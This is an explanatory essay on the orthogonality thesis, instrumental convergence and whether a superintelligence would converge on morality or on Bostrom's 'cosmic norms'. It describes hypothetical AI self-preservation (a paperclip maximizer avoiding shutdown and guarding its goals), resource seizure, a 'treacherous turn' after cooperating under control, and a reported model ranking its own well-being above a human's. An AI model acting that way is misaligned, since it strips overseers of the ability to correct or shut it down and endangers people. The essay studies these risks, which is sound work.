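# Cosmic norms and the claim that a superintelligence would converge on morality

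## The orthogonality thesis and the question at issue

A superintelligence is an agent that far exceeds humans in nearly every cognitive task. According to an old claim, a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover objective morality and follow it, so people need not worry much about what it wants. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the contrary view that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. For example, a highly intelligent agent could want only to make paperclips.

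Bostrom has also made a newer argument, whose conclusion resembles the old claim that a superintelligence would converge on morality. He argues that the cosmos probably contains other advanced civilizations, and that norms may hold among them. A superintelligence would then have reason to follow these cosmic norms, even where it could never reach the civilizations behind them. The argument does not seem to depend on moral truth or on what the superintelligence wants.

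### The paperclip maximizer

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined well-meaning programmers who mistakenly give a superintelligence the top goal of manufacturing paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It bears humans no ill will, but they consist of useful matter and might try to switch it off.

The maximizer wants paperclips for their own sake, so paperclips are its final goal. It wants wire, factories and electricity because they lead to paperclips, so these are instrumental goals. If it learns of a better material than steel, it will stop using steel, but it will still want paperclips because it judges every option by how many paperclips would result. It would judge rewriting its own goals the same way, and a future self with other goals would make fewer paperclips. Bostrom pointed out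 that, by the same reasoning, a superintelligence that started out friendly would stay friendly.

Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whether or not those ends are good. Bostrom (2012) uses the word this way in *The Superintelligent Will* because this is the ability that matters for forecasting what a system will do, and a machine that fails some richer standard of rationality could still be very powerful. Someone who thinks that a truly intelligent being must also be wise may still find the definition rigged. Even under this definition, a few combinations of intelligence and goal are impossible or unstable. A very dim agent may lack the memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent agent with an urgent wish to be stupid will soon reduce its own intelligence.

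### Three claims under one name

People who invoke the orthogonality thesis often have more than one of these claims in mind:

1. The possibility claim: any final goal can go with high intelligence.
2. The likelihood claim: in practice, intelligence does not make good goals likely.
3. The danger claim: a superintelligence with arbitrary goals would therefore act dangerously.

Bostrom defined his thesis as the possibility claim. In a footnote to the 2012 paper, he limits it to logical possibility and warns that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal might still be hard in practice. The *Orthogonality Thesis* page on Arbital, an explanatory website, states the claim as "there exists at least one possible agent", which leaves room for designs that cannot hold certain goals. The page also supports the claim with a thought experiment. Suppose someone offered humanity such valuable goods in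 exchange for paperclips that making paperclips became everyone's top priority. People would plan for paperclips well, and would still remember to harvest food. Planning for a silly goal is no harder than planning for a sensible one, so there is no obvious reason why only a defective mind could do it.

Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* argues at greater length for a narrower version of the thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is not impossibly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. The argument has three stages. The first is theoretical and starts from AIXI, an idealized agent too demanding for any real computer, which pursues whatever reward signal it receives as well as any agent could. If a similar agent with a goal G were asked to design the best G-pursuing machine that could exist in our universe,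 and succeeded, the machine it designed would be a real-world agent with goal G. The second stage concerns machines of human ability. Humans have had an enormous range of goals, and if engineers can build such machines at all, they can presumably build ones with any of these goals. The third stage adds an Oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions. A human-level machine with goal G asks the Oracle what each available act would lead to and picks the act that serves G best. Together they amount to a superintelligence with goal G, so anyone who denies that such a thing is possible must also deny that an Oracle is possible.

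Armstrong did not regard this as proof for the machines that people could actually build, so for those he defended a weaker thesis, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals. He contrasted it with two rival theses, Incompleteness and Convergence. Under Incompleteness, no superintelligence designed by humans could have goals from certain whole categories. Under Convergence, all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals. He thought Convergence very unlikely, because it would have to hold even if designers foresaw it and did everything they could to prevent it. A commenter on an earlier online draft, *General purpose intelligence*, objected that a machine might need philosophical ability to improve itself past some threshold, and that this ability might lead every machine that has it to the same goal. Armstrong replied that he had meant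 to show convergence to be very unlikely, not impossible. The published paper concludes that designers must work to put good goals in, because intelligence alone does not guarantee them.

The likelihood claim needs a different kind of evidence, about how people will build these systems. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that both papers argue for a possibility in language that many readers take as a claim about probability. The post reports a small poll on what the thesis implies, in which 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 picked answers about theoretical possibility instead. These samples are too small to settle much, but the change is roughly what one would expect if readers have both meanings in mind. Armstrong's draft attributes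 the wide range of goals partly to ignorance. He expected that as research advances and it becomes clear who will build the first such machines and how, the range would shrink to the goals the designers wanted, or to a few specific errors.

Some evidence supports the likelihood claim. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. Engineers can train a system to excel at more or less any reward function, and game-playing systems often become skilled at meaningless behavior that collects reward, such as moving in circles indefinitely, instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether training on just any reward could also produce competence across the whole range of real-world tasks. He also notes that an argument that superintelligence is very likely, though not necessarily, moral would be compatible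 with the thesis as stated but would still undercut the worry behind it.

Most recent dissent concerns the likelihood claim, and much of it gives no reason to expect good goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic, arguing that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because the needs of survival and flourishing steer an organism's learning. Even if that also holds for machines that did not evolve, the values in question are those of survival, and many organisms survive without being kind. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants the logical possibility but argues that competition favors agents whose goals involve intelligence and keeping options open, so that any final attractor would be "neither human morality nor paperclips". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's objection is closer to the old claim.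 In a remark quoted at the top of the essay *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, he says that anyone who accepts the "practical version" of the thesis cannot regard education and enlightenment as means of moral improvement. That may be right about humans, who start from broadly similar motives, but it is a weaker guide to a mind that starts with the goal of making paperclips.

Good goals could also turn out to be likely because nearly all developers want them and manage to instill them, rather than because intelligence leads to them. The likelihood claim would then still be true, and there would be less to fear.

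### From strange goals to dangerous conduct

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different final goals to adopt the same instrumental goals. It is the usual reason for doubting that a superintelligence that wanted only paperclips, or only more decimals of pi, would leave everyone else alone, though in principle it might. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces the idea to a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro, who argued that almost any efficient goal-directed system would try to improve itself, protect its goal from change, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Bostrom's list in *The Superintelligent Will* is similar but adds better technology. A paperclip maximizer would have reason to avoid shutdown even without a drive to survive, because it can't make paperclips if it no longer exists.

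Giving an agent a modest goal may not limit the resources it uses. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each further check is worth less than the last, but the agent will keep checking if using resources has no downside for it and it has no better use for them.

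The danger claim needs two premises beyond instrumental convergence, which Tarsney (2025) identifies in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* The first is that developers could not be very confident, before release, that they had trained out the tendency to seek power. The second is that a superhuman agent that valued power would be a catastrophic risk to humanity. The philosophers Gallow and Thorstad dispute the starting premise, finding the existing arguments for convergent power-seeking inadequate. Tarsney tests for convergence by imagining an agent that maximizes expected utility, with a utility function picked at random and no outcome favored in advance. Roughly, a goal is convergent if such an agent would more likely than not pursue it. Power meets this test, but in many situations nobody can rank the agent's options by power without already knowing something about what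 it wants, and the result predicts nothing in those situations. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which is the position people usually have in mind for the paperclip maximizer.

### Beliefs, goals and conduct

Armstrong's argument concerns convergence of final goals, and Omohundro's concerns convergence of instrumental goals. Agents might also converge in their moral beliefs. In Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill discuss whether future people will aim at the good. They require convergence to be both "accurate" and "motivational", because people could recognize what is good and not be moved by it. For superintelligences, it helps to distinguish moral beliefs, final goals, and conduct, since agents can agree in any one of these and differ in the other two.

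Dung discusses amoralists, people who understand morality well enough to write excellent ethics papers and give sound moral advice, but whose moral beliefs don't motivate them to act. An amoralist and a saint might give the same answer to every moral question and live very differently. Some philosophers deny that the amoralist's answers are genuine moral judgments, but that does not change what the amoralist does. A paperclip maximizer could likewise understand morality better than any human philosopher and still keep making paperclips.

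Two agents can have the same final goal and still differ greatly in their behavior and their views about morality. One paperclip maximizer might run in a laboratory where the staff can still switch it off, and make paperclips to order. Another might be beyond anyone's control and be dismantling a continent. One of them might regard morality as a fiction, while the other thinks that there are moral truths but doesn't care about them. Bostrom warned in 2012 that a single agent might move from the first kind of behavior to the second. It cooperates while cooperation yields more of what it wants, and its behavior takes "a sinister turn" when that stops being so. Goals that sound the same can also differ. In later work, Bostrom considers superintelligences that each have the preference "I want high reward". Each "I" refers to a different agent, so one agent's success may be worth nothing to the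 rest.

Agents' conduct can also converge without their values converging. Armstrong gives the example of a person held at gunpoint, whose instrumental goals become whatever the gunman wants, down to the details, while the person's intelligence stays the same. A monk and a burglar threatened with the same gun will both open the safe, but neither has changed his mind about theft, and each has his own reasons for wanting to live.

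Instrumental convergence already implies that agents with different final goals can behave alike. A paperclip maximizer and an AI built to calculate pi would both gather resources, though neither cares about the other's goal. So a defender of the orthogonality thesis has no objection in principle to agents with arbitrary goals behaving alike, and may even rely on it when arguing for the danger claim. The dispute is over which behavior their situation rewards. The LessWrong post *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* makes a similar distinction, finding the case for orthogonality strong for an agent's final goal and weak for how the agent pursues it.

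### The two arguments

The moral-truth argument starts from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. On this argument, a superintelligence would discover these truths because it is better than humans at finding things out, and knowing them would lead it to adopt moral goals and act on them. Bostrom accepted part of this in 2003, when he wrote that a superintelligence could do ethics better than human thinkers to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence. He did not accept that knowing moral truths would lead it to care about them, and in 2012 he argued that the orthogonality thesis could survive even if moral facts exist. If the moral-truth argument works without exception, the possibility claim is false, and there could be no fully informed paperclip maximizer. If it works only as a strong tendency, the likelihood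 claim is false.

The cosmic-norm argument starts from the agent's situation. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that there is probably a cosmic host, meaning an entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale, and that it may support norms. A superintelligence would presumably recognize the reasons for respecting them. Insofar as these reasons are moral, he writes, compliance may depend on whether the superintelligence has moral motives. Insofar as they are prudential, meaning that the agent's own interests are at stake, he expects compliance. On the prudential version, the paperclip maximizer still wants only paperclips, and respects the norms because doing so gets it more of them. Bostrom had allowed for something like this twelve years earlier in *The Superintelligent Will*, which warns that the usual instrumental reasons may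 need important qualifications if a superintelligence suspects that other powerful ones exist. Its footnotes mention agents that treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents elsewhere, and agents that suspect they are living in a simulation.

The prudential version therefore appears to count against only the danger claim, not the possibility or likelihood claims. Goals stay as varied as the orthogonality thesis allows, and conduct converges because the incentives do. Whether this is correct depends on which agents have those incentives. They might include any agent that can plan, whatever it wants. Or they might include only agents that are already alike in some further respect, in which case the argument would rest on a less visible assumption of convergence.

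## The argument that a superintelligence would discover morality and follow it

The moral-truth argument has four premises:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A superintelligence would find them.
3. Recognizing them would motivate it to act on them.
4. That motive would prevail over its other goals.

If any one of these premises is false, a paperclip maximizer that knows everything could still exist. Popular versions of the argument tend not to separate the last three. According to *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a mind vastly smarter than any human would conclude that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would then pursue pleasure. Olle Häggström stated the argument more strictly in 2018. In Dung's reconstruction, it combines moral realism, the claim that moral truths are knowable, and internalism, the view that making a moral judgment involves being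 motivated to act on it. This version states the first three premises and assumes the fourth.

The forum essay does not treat the argument as decisive. Its author puts the chance that the orthogonality thesis is true near 50%, and still sees about an 8% chance that AI ends humanity. The essay mostly targets the likelihood claim, since it considers what would happen as people built such a mind, not whether anyone can imagine an exception.

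### Are there moral truths to find?

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, which Dung cites, about 65% of metaethicists (philosophers who study the nature of moral claims) accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and 26% accepted or leaned toward anti-realism. Realism appeals partly because it fits some strong intuitions. For example, torturing infants for fun seems wrong, and it seems it would still be wrong even if everyone approved.

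A different kind of mind might not share these intuitions. A commenter on the forum essay compares them to Euclid's axioms. Geometers took the axiom about parallel lines as obvious for centuries, until mathematicians found equally consistent geometries without it. A mind that did not start from the premise that suffering is bad might build a moral system as consistent as any human one. Realists can answer that a consistent system may still be false, but they then need some way other than consistency to tell that the human starting points are true.

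The essay gives realism a probability of 85% and raises it to 92.5% with a wager: if realism is false, nothing matters, so people should proceed as if it were true. Such a wager may help people decide which possibility to plan for, but it does not make realism more likely, so it cannot raise the chance that a machine will find moral truths.

In Forethought's essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that if moral realism is true, the correct moral view would strike most people as weird and even alien. It might not favor keeping humans around. The forum essay accepts this possibility and concludes that if killing everyone were objectively good, people should not try to prevent it. So even if the moral-truth argument is entirely correct, it could be little comfort to someone who mainly hopes that humanity survives.

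### Would a superintelligence find them?

In 2003, Bostrom remarked that a superintelligence could surpass humans in moral thinking. He suggested that people who did not know how to evaluate some outcome could ask the machine to estimate how they would have judged it after thinking for a very long time, with better memory and more intelligence. He thought people could hand over many moral questions in this way, but he warned against complacency about the machine's top-level goal, because the entire future might depend on it.

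The forum essay defends the second premise by comparing morality with mathematics. An AI that took over the world would have to know calculus, and it would surely know that there can't be married bachelors. If it can grasp abstract truths like these without observation, it should be able to grasp moral ones too. Dung summarizes a more empirical argument from the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. Railton cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, engineers could not easily remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence.

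The comparison with calculus has a weakness. A paperclip maximizer with false beliefs about calculus will launch rockets that miss, so it will have reason to correct those beliefs, but a false belief about whether suffering is bad need not interfere with any of its plans. It needs to know what humans believe about suffering so that it can predict and deceive them, but those are facts about psychology. On the form of realism that the essay defends, moral facts are not part of the physical universe, so a mind could predict every physical event without knowing them. A superintelligence might still discover them through general ability alone, but it would lack the practical reason it has to learn mathematics.

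Bostrom allowed in 2012 that an agent might be superb at planning and still lack some faculty needed to fully understand moral facts. Dung rejects the argument as a whole but grants that a superintelligence might answer moral questions better than anyone else. If there are moral truths, the second premise is probably more plausible than the third and fourth.

### Internalism and externalism

Motivational internalism is the view that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation with it, so anyone who sincerely believes that stealing is wrong is at least a little averse to stealing. Externalists think a person could sincerely believe this and be no less inclined to steal. On their view, moral judgments move people only when combined with a separate desire, such as the desire to be good.

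The third premise is much easier to defend if internalism is true. In the same survey, about 41% of metaethicists accepted or leaned toward internalism, and 45% toward externalism. If their views on internalism were independent of their views on realism, about 27% would favor both internalism and realism. The real share is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists seem more likely to be externalists.

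David Hume held that beliefs cannot motivate action without some desire. If so, learning a moral truth would motivate a superintelligence only if it already had a relevant desire. Bostrom thinks that Hume's view supports the orthogonality thesis but that the thesis could hold without it, for any of three reasons. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation from its moral beliefs. It might be highly intelligent without having the particular beliefs that motivate action. Or a powerful system might have nothing that corresponds to human beliefs and desires, so a theory of how beliefs motivate people would not apply to it.

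Many internalists also hold only a conditional version of their view, on which moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A paperclip maximizer is not psychologically normal. Dung sets this aside and argues that even the strongest form of internalism does not show that a superintelligence would act morally. In his view, internalism is a claim about which states of mind count as moral judgments, not about what those states will cause. A strong internalist says that an amoralist does not judge anything to be wrong, and perhaps uses the word to mean only what other people call wrong. A strong internalist would say the same of a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, but this does not rule out such a machine.

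A defender could reply that if genuine moral judgment requires motivation, a machine without that motivation does not fully know the moral truth, which a superintelligence ought to know. But this reply saves the third premise by making the second harder to satisfy. Moral knowledge would now include being moved in the right way, and skill at prediction and engineering does not guarantee that.

### Would the moral motive win?

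An agent can have some motive to do right and still do wrong. Many people believe they ought to give more to charity but don't do so. Moorhouse and MacAskill also distinguish wanting to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be, from wanting particular things that one believes are good. Someone who helps the poor because they like doing so would carry on even after learning that something else was better. A superintelligence that cared about honesty or human health in this second way would not follow the moral truth if it conflicted with those concerns.

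The forum essay gives two answers to Bostrom's point about overriding desires. First, it says that developers don't write desires into an AI but train it and accept whatever develops. That is largely true, but training could also leave an AI with strong desires that nobody chose. Second, it argues that an agent fixated on paperclips would see that pleasure was better once it had experienced it, much as humans have reasoned their way past some forms of disgust. One commenter asks why a paperclip maximizer capable of pleasure would feel it about anything except making paperclips. The author replies that it would alter itself to feel more pleasure. Such a machine would be devoted to its own enjoyment, and the author accepts that it might turn the world into paperclips. The author adds that this could be fine if the machine were happy enough, which few people who are not utilitarians will find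 reassuring.

Another commenter describes the maximizer as a program that compares two possible futures and returns whichever contains more paperclips. Such a program would ignore suffering unless someone added code to make it take suffering into account. This description fits an agent with an explicit utility function (a rule that scores every outcome). It fits a neural network less clearly, because a network's goals, if it has any, emerge from training together with its abilities. The essay's author makes roughly this reply.

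Even a moral motive strong enough to override an AI's other goals might never arise. A paperclip maximizer that expected moral knowledge to change its goals would have reason to avoid that knowledge, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that people, too, may prefer not to acquire moral beliefs if such beliefs are strongly motivating, which may be why they dislike lectures on charity. Humans do seem to revise their final goals, but Dung suggests that our truly final goals may be more like the drives for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons away. Dung also suggests that training may fix an AI's goals through a process independent of its reasoning.

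An agent can best defend its old goals when they are already settled and it can see the threat to them coming. An AI that gained moral understanding early, while training was still shaping its goals, would have no settled goals to protect. It could end up with good goals, though its training would be much of the reason.

### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit argued that some desires are irrational in themselves, however well a person acts on them. His example, from 1984, is a hedonist who cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, though he has no false beliefs and will mind the pain as much as anyone when Tuesday arrives. The forum essay uses the case to argue that reason can criticize goals as well as means. On this view, a fully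 rational person would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and a fully rational machine would likewise see that happiness matters more than paperclips.

Bostrom takes no position on whether the hedonist is irrational. The hedonist could lack some sensitivity to "objective reason" and still have all the skill at planning that Bostrom means by intelligence. This instrumental skill need not include sensitivity to moral reasons either. The forum essay objects that instrumental rationality is only a part of rationality, and that there is no more reason to expect a machine with that part alone than one that reasons well about everything except black holes. But unlike a mistake about black holes, a mistake about what is worth wanting may never lead to a wrong prediction.

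The philosopher Sharon Street questioned whether the hedonist's indifference is irrational. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) summarizes her discussion, which begins with Hortense, a woman who has the pattern of concern Parfit described. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she must arrange beforehand for thugs to drag her to the hospital. The plan has to work even though she will remember every detail of it on Tuesday. Street describes Hortense as a person at war with herself. She then imagines someone without this conflict, whose psychology changes every seven days so that on Tuesdays he still feels pain but is perfectly calm about it. His indifference to future Tuesdays is strange but coherent.

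Richard Chappell (2009) replied in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* that the case calls for another interpretation. He observed that the calm man could work out that it was Tuesday from his own reaction to pain. Petersen takes this to mean that the man was never really indifferent to Tuesdays, because he always avoids the distress that pain normally causes, and pain causes him none on Tuesdays.

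So the clearest irrationality in these cases comes from a conflict between a person's earlier and later desires. A paperclip maximizer has no such conflict, since it always wants the same thing. If the man with Parfit's indifference is irrational only because his desires conflict in this way, his case gives no reason to think that the maximizer is irrational too.

### Korsgaard and the coherent Caligula

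Some philosophers think that coherence is enough to make an agent moral. In her lectures *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) defended a version of this view that goes back to Immanuel Kant. Roughly, the argument is that an agent that can reflect on its desires has to decide whether to treat them as reasons. To treat its own ends as worth pursuing, it must value itself as a being that sets ends. Because reasons are public rather than private to whoever has them, it must also value other such beings. If this is right, and a superintelligence must be coherent, then every superintelligence will be moral.

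Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*, responded with a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants to maximize suffering, is thoroughly consistent, and regrets nothing. A follower of Korsgaard has to say that he contradicts himself, because he treats his own choices as a source of reasons and ignores the choices of his victims. Caligula could answer that he values suffering, not choosers, himself included. A paperclip maximizer could defend itself in the same way. Whether this defense succeeds depends largely on whether reasons are public in Korsgaard's sense, which many philosophers doubt.

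### Petersen's route from paperclips to ethics

Petersen agrees that the appeal to coherence alone is highly controversial. He argues that a superintelligence would also have certain beliefs about itself, and that coherence together with these beliefs would lead it to ethics.

He starts from the difficulty of specifying a goal. Even a goal as simple-sounding as "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometers long, clips in a simulated world, or clips that nobody can use because all the paper and people have been used to make more clips. Programmers could answer a few of these questions in advance, but not all. A machine with a goal of any complexity will therefore have to learn what its goal is, and Bostrom's own proposals for giving machines human values also rely on learning.

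Petersen argues that a machine could learn its final goal, despite a problem he calls Hume's dilemma, which seems to rule this out. Learning needs a standard of correctness, and there is no higher standard for judging a final goal. If the machine revises its goal for a reason, the source of that reason was its real final goal all along. If it revises the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and it has learned nothing. Petersen's answer is that agents can start with a vague goal and make it more specific, guided by how well everything they believe and want fits together. For example, a goal that both requires and forbids clips under 20 nanometers has to be revised. One of Bostrom's proposals works in a similar way. The machine assigns each of many possible utility functions a probability of being the right one, then acts on the weighted average. Its beliefs about the world help to settle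 its goal, which in turn helps to settle what it investigates.

The next steps of the argument concern an agent's future selves. Hortense is incoherent because she plots against her own future self, so a coherent agent must be able to rely on its future selves to carry out its plans. For software, however, it is unclear what counts as a future self, because a program can copy itself, split, merge memories and move between machines. Bostrom suggested that it might be better to follow the "teleological thread", the continuing line of agents that share a goal, than any particular body. A machine that accepts this will see no deep difference between a later version of itself and a separate descendant with the same goal.

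Petersen then follows the thread back from the machine to its designers. The machine can see that they directed it toward their goal, just as it directs its successors toward its own. To find out what its unfinished goal is, it should therefore look at what they wanted. For example, people who want paperclips want ones that hold paper. If the designer was a mad scientist bent on revenge, the machine will notice that she too belongs to longer threads, and that no sharp line separates her goals from other people's. It will then look for the most coherent combination of everyone's goals. Petersen thinks that this kind of reasoning plausibly just is ethical reasoning, and that a superintelligence would be exceptionally good at it.

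The weakest step is the backward one. Evolution shaped human desires in ways that promoted reproduction, but people who learn this do not conclude that they should have as many children as possible, and using contraception is not incoherent. Knowing where a goal came from helps an agent work out its purpose, but the agent also needs a reason to care about that purpose. A machine would have that reason if its designers had defined its goal as "whatever we intended", but then they would already have solved much of the problem. The last step has a similar gap, because a machine can study everyone's goals without giving them any weight. Gibbard's Caligula, for example, would study his victims' goals closely.

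Petersen also admits an exception. Engineers might be able to specify a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy, shape and size, and this simple goal might be enough to drive a superintelligence. It would then have nothing to learn about its goal, and people "would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, because the argument needs many plausible claims to all be true. Six independent claims, each 82% likely, would give about the same figure.

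### Evidence from human agreement

If intelligence leads minds toward moral truth, humans might show signs of it. Scott Aaronson's example, which the forum essay and Dung repeat, is that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Werner Heisenberg is the best-known exception. But these scientists started with ordinary human motives. As a commenter on the essay points out, a child who learns that theft hurts its victims may stop stealing, while a psychopath who learns this may not.

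In Forethought's essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that people would widely converge on the correct moral views and be motivated to act on them, even with superintelligent advisers. Much present agreement concerns things like health and wealth, which serve almost any goal, and it may not last once technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims directly. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two people who start from the same spot will be close together after each walks 10 meters but may be far apart after 100 miles.

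Past convergence may also reflect pressure more than discovery. In 1890, after long pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church reported a divine revelation against polygamy, and the Church gave it up. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Here outside incentives changed conduct first, and beliefs followed. A defender of the cosmic-norm argument might find this encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the new belief was true.

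Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is a dilemma. If moral realism is true, people are more likely to arrive at the same moral beliefs, but those beliefs are likely to require things that people don't want to do. If realism is false and morality depends in some way on each person's own attitudes, people will find their own morality easier to follow but have less reason to end up with the same one. Even two classical utilitarians, who want only to maximize happiness, could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in a minority that aims at the good and bargains with everyone else. For example, people with common-sense values might take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the utilitarians. Such a bargain doesn't require agreement about values, though threats could ruin it.

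### Do language models' values converge?

Language models allow a more direct test, since researchers can compare many systems of different ability. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models pairs of these outcomes and made each model choose one, repeating the questions with the order swapped. They then fitted a utility to every outcome in the form of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model picks outcome x over outcome y is then

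P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the standard function that turns such a score into a probability. An outcome with a much higher mean nearly always wins, and one with a slightly higher mean wins a little more than half the time.

The larger models were more consistent, and the rate of circular preferences, where a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x, fell below 1% in the largest. To test for convergence, the researchers compared each model's utilities with every other model's and ordered the models by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. More capable models had more similar utilities, and models with neighboring scores differed less as the scores rose.

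The moral-truth argument would predict this convergence, but some of the preferences don't look like moral discoveries. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and that it ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the models converge because they learn from overlapping data. Two students who study the same textbook more thoroughly will give more similar answers, including where the textbook is wrong. A realist could reply that human writing contains moral knowledge just as it contains physics. Even if so, models that absorb it would be learning what humans already think, and the second premise needs a superintelligence that can go beyond this.

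Later studies mostly fit the training-data explanation. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, keep value biases from the models they are built on. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) deals more with the sameness of models' outputs, such as their metaphors, than with their values, but its experiments indicate that later training amplifies patterns already in the base model rather than introducing them. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), the values of successive GPT models from GPT-2 to GPT-5 grew more tightly clustered. But alignment training, which developers use to make models behave as intended, moved different models' values in different directions, so developers can evidently steer the result to some extent.

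*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) comes closer to testing whether reflection leads to shared values. In 54 runs, models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts. Three values appeared across all the models, but they were already in the first prompts. Rewriting a prompt is a limited form of reflection, so the result is only weak evidence against moral discovery. A better test would use models trained on separate data, some of it stripped of moral discussion.

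On moral questions, the findings conflict. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations with human preferences. The distance from those preferences scaled as model size to the power of −0.10, so a model has to be about a thousand times larger to halve it. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that moral truth would look alien, getting closer to the average human is not progress toward it. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave models a questionnaire on which kinds of moral consideration they rely on. More capable models differed more, both from one another and from a representative sample of Americans.

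The two results may be compatible, because models can reach the same verdicts for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), three leading models matched the majority verdict of human annotators about 88% of the time, and leading models agreed with each other on about 91% of verdicts. However, the models gave the various moral grounds in different proportions than humans did.

### From knowing to acting

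All of these studies measure what models say or the hypothetical choices they make. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences affect how well a model works. They first confirmed that seven models had coherent preferences, which predicted new choices with 94% accuracy on average. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Blind judges preferred the work done for the favored outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

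The models could do better work, since judges preferred their output about 77% of the time when the prompt simply stressed how important it was to perform well. Moral content also had some effect, since the models did worse work when winning would fund something harmful. But Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid, so this looks more like a trained reaction than a moral discovery. These models are far from superintelligent, and a future system might connect its preferences to its actions much more closely. Still, their behavior shows that a system can rank outcomes consistently without working any harder for the ones it ranks highest.

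The moral-truth argument has a similar gap. Its defenders can make a fair case that a superintelligence would answer moral questions well, but they have no comparable case that it would act on the answers. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways intelligence might lead a machine to treat people well. It might gain something by doing so, it might keep a benevolent disposition it already had, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each of these insufficient or unlikely unless people deliberately designed for it. The moral-truth argument requires the machine to come to care about what is good, while the prudential version of the cosmic-norm argument requires only that the machine has something to gain.

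## What cosmic norms are and why they might exist

A superintelligence has something to gain from following cosmic norms only if they exist, or at least might exist. In his 2024 draft outline, Bostrom writes that there "probably is" a cosmic host but only that there "may be" cosmic norms.

### The case for a cosmic host

By "cosmos" Bostrom means everything that exists, including any universes besides our own. The host that dominates at this scale could be a single god or a vast number of galaxy-sized civilizations. He lists several ways for a host to exist:

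- People might be living in a computer simulation, in which case there is at least one simulator.
- The universe might be infinite or extremely large, and so contain many advanced civilizations.
- There might be many other universes, as some theories in physics suggest.
- There might be a god or gods.
- Humans might build superintelligences that themselves become a host.

According to the argument from the size of the universe, if space is flat or open, is roughly the same everywhere, and does not loop back on itself, then it is infinite and contains infinitely many civilizations. Bostrom is much less sure about the observable universe. He says other civilizations might exist there, but that this is arguably not even likely. So the argument mostly supports the existence of civilizations too far away ever to contact Earth.

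He cites string theory and some theories of cosmic inflation in support of other universes. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. This strongly suggests that advanced civilizations exist in some branches, but those branches might have so little weight that they should not count for much. The interpretation could still affect how likely it is that people live in a simulation. Suppose a quantum coin toss decides whether a simulator arises, and that any simulator would create vast numbers of simulated people. If only one outcome happens, there is about a 50% chance that we are living in a simulation. If both happen, simulated people certainly exist and greatly outnumber everyone else, so we are probably among them.

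The 50% figure depends on the assumption that a person's own existence is no evidence about how many observers there are. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, a disputed principle, a person's existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. If the principle is correct, a host is more likely.

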